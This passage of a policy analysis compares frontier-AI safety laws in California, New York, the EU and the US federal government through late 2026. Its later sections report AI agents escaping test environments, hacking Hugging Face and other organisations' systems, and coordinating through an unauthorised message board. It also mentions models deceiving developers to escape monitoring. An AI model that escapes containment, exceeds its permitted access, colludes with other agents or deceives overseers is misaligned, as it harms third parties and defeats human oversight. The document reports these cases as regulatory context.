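The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered events that only showed a greater risk of disaster, such as a model acting on its own or a failure of the developer's controls. Under the two current laws, a loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures somebody, or leads to a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The laws make an exception for models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring,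 but not when this happens in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, so comparing deadlines alone would miss how many incidents the amendment removed from the reporting requirement.

The revenue threshold also creates a gap in enforcement. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it faces no fine under either law if it doesn't, because both reserve their fines for large developers.

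### Who objected, and when the provisions went

SB 1047 lost some provisions before it reached Newsom. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a version that would have created a state body to oversee frontier models. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. The company wanted no new agency and no enforcement unless a disaster had happened or was imminent, because it doubted that officials could write good detailed rules for such a young field. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee restricted the largest fines and replaced the agency with a board that had much narrower powers. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

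Other developers opposed the whole bill. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta objected that the bill would hold developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, responsible for what other people did with them. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill.

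Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 blocked the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the damages. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by size instead of by how people used them, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones in harmless settings.

Wiener brought audits back in July 2025, when he amended SB 53 to require them every year from 2030. The Assembly removed the requirement in its amendments of 5 September, which are listed in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying. Trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, but it is less clear than in 2024 who asked for the audits to be removed.

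Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a suppressed test result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts.

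A draft of New York's AI safety bill, printed by the State Senate on 3 June 2025, required an independent audit every year and banned retaliation against employees who reported a serious danger. The version that passed later that month did neither. It also made developers less responsible for harm done by users. The draft held developers responsible if they had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, while the passed bill did so only if their conduct was a substantial factor in the harm and they could have foreseen and reasonably prevented it.

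The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill unworkable that June. The bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that big technology firms had spent millions lobbying against it. Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, she signed on the condition that legislators bring the law closer to California's.

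They did so in an amending act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. It removed the release ban, the duty to install safeguards and the attorney general's power to seek court orders. It also cut the maximum fine by 90% and moved the starting date from March 2026 to 1 January 2027. In return, New York gained an office in its Department of Financial Services, with no equivalent in California's law, that can write rules, request further disclosures and charge developers for its costs.

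### The case for the milder laws

SB 1047 would have required developers to avoid "unreasonable" risks before anyone had agreed how to measure them. Auditors would have had to follow best practices that hardly existed. An audit under those conditions could have given false reassurance, much like the reassurance the FAA got from people on Boeing's payroll. Rules fixed in 2024 might also have committed companies to tests that soon became useless.

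After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, partly because these would produce evidence needed for later rules. SB 53 cites the report in its findings, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes the law as reflecting the group's work.

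Open-source developers objected to being held responsible for models they no longer controlled. Wiener partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown requirement to models the developer still controlled, but developers would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk. Someone who downloads a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply, so Meta might have been able to comply only by showing that a model was safe without them or by not releasing it. The requirement could therefore have deprived researchers and small companies of useful models that posed little danger.

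Under SB 53, a large developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which was previously a voluntary policy it could ignore without legal penalty. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are valuable because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

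### The sponsors' and critics' reply

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 mainly because, he said, regulating models by size would give the public false reassurance. That objection applies equally to SB 53, the 2025 bill, which uses the same computing threshold and has a revenue threshold that concentrates the law even more on large companies. His objection therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two California bills.

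The expert report doesn't explain the loss of the audits either, since it named third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency. The matching sentence in SB 53's findings mentions only the last two. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the developer can comply by saying that it rarely uses them.

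The argument about missing evidence is also partly circular, because audits and near-miss reports are two of the main ways to get evidence. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse could have served as a warning to Three Mile Island, but a rule like SB 53's would not have required a report because nobody was hurt.

Critics can also point out that each developer writes its own framework. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Fines for broken promises may encourage developers to make vaguer ones, since it is hard to prove that a developer failed to "consider" a test result.

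Supporters of SB 1047 rejected the claim that the danger was too speculative for binding rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter from current and former employees of frontier companies, who warned of risks as serious as human extinction and noted that the companies had acknowledged them. The open-source objection is stronger, but it applies mainly to responsibility for modified copies and does not justify dropping audits or incident reports for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

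### How the laws have worked

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, while New York's law had not yet taken effect in early December. Outsiders know little about how many incidents companies have reported, because California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The state's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027, along with recommendations on whether to change the thresholds. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Illinois has followed with its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a mix of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

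So far, outsiders have done some of the checking. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group believes this may have broken SB 53. If a court agreed, the fine could be up to $1 million per violation.

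In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, which Wiener called a mistake. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours because it involved a model acting on its own and a failure of controls.

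However, the stricter bills might not have prevented the attack. Their release bans did not apply to models under evaluation. SB 1047 also imposed duties that began before training, including duties to take reasonable care and to be able to shut a model down. But a shutdown switch is useful only if someone notices the problem, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards".

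### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws instead of SB 53. One forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions.

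OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit shows how liability can work without a specific safety standard. After an accident, a judge could decide what precautions OpenAI should have taken and order it to take them in future. That remedy is broader than any in SB 53, and it doesn't require legislators to have foreseen the accident.

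The size of any fine is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. It also reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each person who received a misleading assurance as a separate violation, as California courts have done in some consumer cases, the total could reach billions.

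Liability is also slow. Bonta sued almost four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. California's DMV was able to take Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways within six days of an incident because Waymo needed its permit to operate. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have entitled the attorney general to see a developer's full safety plan and audit report on request, so the state would have started with more information.

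### The dilution test

The amendment to the RAISE Act meets all three conditions. The second version of the law removes the release ban and court orders, narrows the definition of an incident and lowers the fines. Hochul made the change a condition of signing after the industry campaigned against the bill. Matching California's law is a legitimate reason for the change, since companies save money when state laws match. But it is not new evidence about risk or cost, and New York still departed from California's text on deadlines and oversight. The new office could reverse some of the weakening by writing rules.

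The veto of SB 1047 also counts as a case of political pressure lowering a safety standard. The legislature had passed a stricter standard, the companies' letters are on record, and Newsom later signed SB 53 despite his objection to regulating by size. Evidence that emerged after the veto pointed towards more protection, and SB 53's findings refer to advances in capability that could pose catastrophic risks. The August 2024 changes to SB 1047 are a milder case because Anthropic's doubts about a new agency were reasonable, though they rested on a judgement about officials' competence rather than a new finding.

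Removing audits from SB 53 was probably dilution too, since the governor's own experts had supported outside evaluation, but there is less evidence of who caused it. Limiting the shutdown requirement to models the developer controls was not dilution, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

SB 53 raised the legal standard in California, which had no safety law for frontier models until 2026. The argument that there was too little evidence to justify stricter rules has weakened since the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators will need a different reason to keep a definition of "incident" that excludes such an attack.

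## The European Union: the delayed rules for high-risk AI

California and New York let each AI developer write its own safety framework. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead sets requirements that many AI systems must meet before sale, modelled on EU law for lifts, toys and medical devices. The Act is the closest any large government has come to treating AI like an established product. Its main requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days earlier.

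### How the Act borrows from product-safety law

Under EU product law, legislators write short, general requirements, and private standards bodies work out the technical detail. If the European Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A maker that follows this "harmonised standard" gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the product complies unless they can show otherwise. A maker may prove compliance another way, but that usually takes longer and leaves more doubt. Depending on the product, the maker assesses compliance itself or pays an independent body to do so. National authorities check products on sale and can order a recall.

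The AI Act applies this method based on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. It imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems and lighter duties, mostly about disclosure, on systems such as chatbots. It sets no rules for the rest.

The Act counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs independent assessment, such as the software in a surgical robot. A system also counts if its use is on the Act's list, which includes sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring borrowers and recognising faces at a distance. The developer must reduce foreseeable risks, check the training data for errors and bias, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. After the sale, the developer must monitor the system and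 report serious incidents.

On paper, these rules are stricter than any of the American state laws, because the company bears the burden of proof and the authorities can take a system off the market. But the checking is weaker than it sounds, because among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. A company selling software that rejects job applicants would certify its own product, as American carmakers do.

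### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Secondary sources disagree about when the EU adopted it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the date as 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council of member states approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

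| Subject | Act of 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | The Act's requirements apply directly | The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| "Safety component" | No explicit exclusions | Excludes software used only for convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people |
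| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| Invisible marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban on AI systems that make them | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
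| The Commission's AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models, and systems that a company builds on its own model | Becomes the sole supervisor of most such systems, including those built on a model from the same corporate group, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |

The list of high-risk uses and nearly all the requirements for them stayed the same. Parliament and the Council also rejected parts of the Commission's plan. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have moved the duty to promote AI knowledge from companies to governments. It would also have ended public registration for systems whose makers judge them not to be high-risk despite their having a listed use. The final law kept the duty on companies but weakened it, and kept registration with a shorter form. In California and New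 York, by contrast, the AI bills mostly lost provisions as they advanced.

An exemption for older systems may reduce protection more than the new dates do. The 2024 Act already exempted most high-risk systems that were on sale before the rules began, until their makers significantly changed the design. Postponing the rules by 16 months extends this exemption to every listed system that reaches the market during that time. The Omnibus also makes clear that selling a single unit before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model.

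If one company launches a program for sorting job applications in November 2027 and a competitor launches an equivalent one in January 2028, only the competitor has to meet the requirements. The first company can keep selling its version as long as the design stays the same. American law gave the same advantage to the 62,000 chemicals already in use in 1976. The effect should be smaller for AI, because companies update software far more often than they reformulate solvents, and a significant design change ends the exemption. But the exemption also gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs stay the same.

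### Late standards

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Both claims are true. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies should manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

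National governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

Without standards, companies would have had to guess how much accuracy or human oversight was enough, and national authorities could have given different answers. The length of the delay also looks reasonable, because if most of the standards appear by early 2027, companies will have less than a year to apply them. Banks that use AI to score borrowers had an interest in more time, and Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that they welcomed the delay.

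This explanation is incomplete, however. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to produce standards, but the Commission didn't do so. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee drafting the standards worked for companies or consultancies. Some of the companies that gained from the delay had therefore helped to run the process that caused it, though there is no sign that they stalled on purpose, and a committee without industry engineers would probably write bad standards.

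### Lobbying and pressure from Washington

Companies and governments had been asking for a delay, or for weaker rules, well before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

| Date | Document or speech | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | US Vice President JD Vance, at a summit in Paris | Excessive regulation could kill the AI industry |
| April 2025 | Letter from the US mission to the EU | Objected to the draft code for general-purpose models |
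| June 2025 | Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology | The EU should not rule out a postponement if standards were late |
| July 2025 | Open letter from the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral | Asked for a two-year pause, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models |
| July 2025 | Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier | There would be no pause |
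| August 2025 | Joint EU–US statement on trade | Both sides would address "unjustified digital trade barriers" |
| September 2025 | Mario Draghi, who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness | The high-risk rules should wait until their drawbacks were better understood |
| November 2025 | The Commission's proposal | Delayed the high-risk rules |

The Commission refused a pause in July 2025, after the standards had missed their first deadline, and proposed one four months later. By then the standards had also missed their second deadline, Draghi had backed a pause, and the EU had signed the trade statement. The timing therefore fits either explanation, late standards or political pressure. Virkkunen's remark in June suggests that the Commission took the technical problem seriously before the companies published their letter, but the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials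 had talked to the Trump administration about adjusting the Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that technology companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, about a third more than two years earlier. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that big technology companies lobbied for more time and simpler rules, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry.

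Merz's complaint is most relevant to machinery, one of Germany's largest export industries. Late standards can explain why the rules for AI in machines start later, but not why the EU moved those rules into a different law. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the list of regulated products delayed a final deal that negotiators had expected in late April 2026. The official reason for moving machinery, that the two laws overlapped, is plausible, but other products on the list also have overlapping laws and stayed under the Act.

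The companies' letter asked for two years' relief from both sets of rules. They got 16 months for listed uses, 12 for regulated products and nothing for general-purpose models. If lobbying alone had decided the outcome, the rules for general-purpose models would probably have been the first to be delayed, because American companies and the American government cared most about them. But the Commission needed no harmonised standards to enforce those rules, so there was no technical excuse for a delay.

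### The separate rules for general-purpose models

Lobbying had shaped those rules earlier. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, in a paper that Time magazine published the following year. In June 2023 Parliament voted to make every developer of a foundation model, roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose model, assess and reduce its risks before release. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties, while the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were lobbying against strict rules. The final Act was a compromise that requires all developers to document their models and respect copyright. Only developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with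 more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer must say in advance how much systemic risk it would accept, and must normally bring in outside evaluators, which SB 53 does not require. Signing is voluntary, and the code does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

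The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times what California can fine a company for one violation of SB 53.

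The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It already had a serious case to consider, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post.

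In September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause, warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also got into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was studying their answers in early December and could open formal investigations that month. The Commission had not yet fined anyone.

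The Act may not cover what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about what it covers. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. But it also requires developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and an attack on another company's computers is no longer just a test. If the exemption applies, the EU's law will have the same kind of gap as California's law, which excludes most incidents in which nobody is hurt.

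### Too strict, or too late

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time, with changes that were "more cosmetic than real". The claim about the Omnibus is largely right about the text, since most companies will have to do in December 2027 nearly everything they would have had to do in August 2026. The complaint about the Act's demands also has some force. A small firm that makes exam-marking software poses no danger to life, yet it must produce the kind of risk file expected for a medical device. Laws on discrimination and data protection already forbid some of the harms that the Act aims to prevent.

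However, those laws mostly help people after they have been harmed, and only if they know about it. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, let alone why. This is the best argument for making the company test its system beforehand, and it is also why critics think the delay does some harm. Haynes reports that some civil society groups called the Omnibus a retreat from hard-won rights. By November 2026, such groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

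The Omnibus says that it simplifies the rules "without reducing the level of protection", but it does reduce protection during the delay, because a company may sell a listed system that nobody has assessed under the Act. How much harm this does is unknown, because the EU also postponed the duty to file the incident reports that might reveal it.

The rules could also be delayed again, as happened with the American airbag rule. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time but doesn't specify what happens if they are late again.

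### The dilution test

The delay of the high-risk rules clearly meets the first two conditions. The 2024 Act set an earlier date, and the EU abandoned it after companies, governments and Draghi publicly asked for more time. The delay doesn't clearly meet the third condition. The standards were verifiably late, and the problem was large enough to justify a postponement of about this length. Politics may have made the Commission more willing to delay and less willing to write its own specifications, but the delay by itself is not a convincing case of dilution.

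The wider exemption for older systems is a better candidate for a case where political pressure lowered the standard. Late standards justify giving companies more time, but not permanently exempting systems that went on sale during that time. The EU could have set a later deadline for those systems, as it did for systems meant for public authorities. However, no known document connects the lobbying to this clause, and the exemption may have grown simply because legislators moved the date it depended on.

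It is too early to say whether the standard for machinery will fall. If the Commission's new requirements match the Act's by August 2028, the move will have changed only which law contains them. The softer duty on staff knowledge lowers the standard slightly at most, since the legislators cited evidence that the original duty burdened small companies. The new bans raised the standard.

The 2023 compromise over general-purpose models meets the test better than anything in the Omnibus. Parliament had voted for stricter duties, and three governments opposed them in writing, mainly citing European competitiveness rather than new evidence of lower risk. Exempting small models from the heavier duties was reasonable, but computing power is a crude measure of which models are dangerous. The resulting rules are still stricter than California's, and the Commission has so far kept to its timetable for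 enforcing them.

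## The US federal government: from deregulation to the 2026 accord and licensing bills

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but no American agency has that power by statute because Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. President Trump began his second term in January 2025 by repealing most of the existing federal requirements. By June 2026 his administration was restricting one company's models and managing the launch of another's, and in September it obtained voluntary safety promises from six companies. Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would go much further.

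### Repeal and preemption

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made American "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy.

The administration and its allies in Congress then sought preemption, meaning a federal law or order that would override state AI laws. They argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, which is a reasonable concern for a product sold online. But preemption maintains protection only if the federal rule is at least as strict as the state rules it replaces, and in 2025 there was no federal rule.

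| Date | Attempt at preemption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, in a budget bill | Passed the House; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Proposal to add preemption to the annual defence bill | Left out |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | The Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year override | Its rules for frontier models became a separate bill |
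| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Many Democrats rejected it over preemption |
| September 2026 | Senate draft with an override and a power to block models | No agreement by October |

An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the December 2025 order worked indirectly. It sought a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*, and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department later intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law doesn't address catastrophic risk. In March 2026 the White House also urged Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI.

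The June 2026 draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered more in exchange for preemption. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 90-day violation could therefore have cost $90 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

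### Federal control over model releases

The administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, in April 2026. Some officials began to talk about an "FDA for AI". Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) reports that he feared America would lose its technological edge. He signed a version with voluntary vetting on 2 June.

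This order, Executive Order 14409, gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The agencies use the tests to set how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers are meant to ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, the government gets access up to 30 days before the wider release, and selected partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

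This is a capability threshold much like the ones developers set for themselves, except that the government runs the tests and keeps them secret. The tests measure hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not meet the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order expressly rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing" scheme, as the May draft did.

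The Commerce Department used a stronger power in the same month. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter after researchers found ways around the safeguards on Mythos and a related model, Fable, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). With such a letter, the department can require a particular company to get a licence to export a particular item, without writing a public rule. Mills describes this as the first direct use of export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

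The government also managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model that June. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies considered this improvised system more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Some of the industry's billionaires had donated heavily to Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. Their companies now wanted formal rules, at least so that they would know what the government would demand.

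By autumn, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also treats approval before release as the administration's current approach. In mid-October the administration still had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The legal basis for this is thin. The June order gives nobody the power to refuse a release. Export law lets the Commerce Department control transfers to foreigners and foreign countries, but not whether Americans may use a model. That power may still be enough to make a company cooperate, because frontier developers sell to customers worldwide and employ many foreign engineers. The FDA, by contrast, has a statute that specifies what proof it must demand, and a company can contest a refusal in court.

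A system without published criteria can be strict and still be unreliable. The government could hold back a dangerous model one month and let a similar one through the next, and nobody outside the government could tell whether it had a technical reason for treating them differently. This matters particularly for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unpopular with Trump's supporters. The letter's stated reason, weak safeguards, was legitimate, but outsiders have no public standard for judging the decision.

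### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the most serious of several incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

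These incidents exposed a gap in the June order, which gives the government access to a finished model shortly before release. The agents did their damage earlier, while developers were still testing them.

In late September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned soon afterwards. He wrote in an essay that companies like OpenAI "need to run like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with backups for inevitable human error (quoted in Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

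The incidents led to demands for binding rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add model containment requirements to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for mandatory audits and government-set standards. They also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

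### The Accord layer by layer

The White House responded with a one-page accord, not counting the signatures. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord has four layers but originally had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

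| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use; keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
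| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the teams' and auditors' reports and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers address a real weakness. At Boeing, engineers' doubts about MCAS never reached the FAA. Under the accord, a safety team's warnings should reach directors who don't depend on the managers responsible for the launch. The promise on internal controls also covers training, when the summer's incidents happened, and biological and chemical risks, which the tests under the June order do not cover.

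The dates are less reassuring, because each company will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place. Since the company will write those standards itself, the auditor can report only that it follows its own rules, unless the contract allows a wider opinion. The commitment on the board committee is also weaker than the others, because the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

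### The defence of the Accord, and what it lacks

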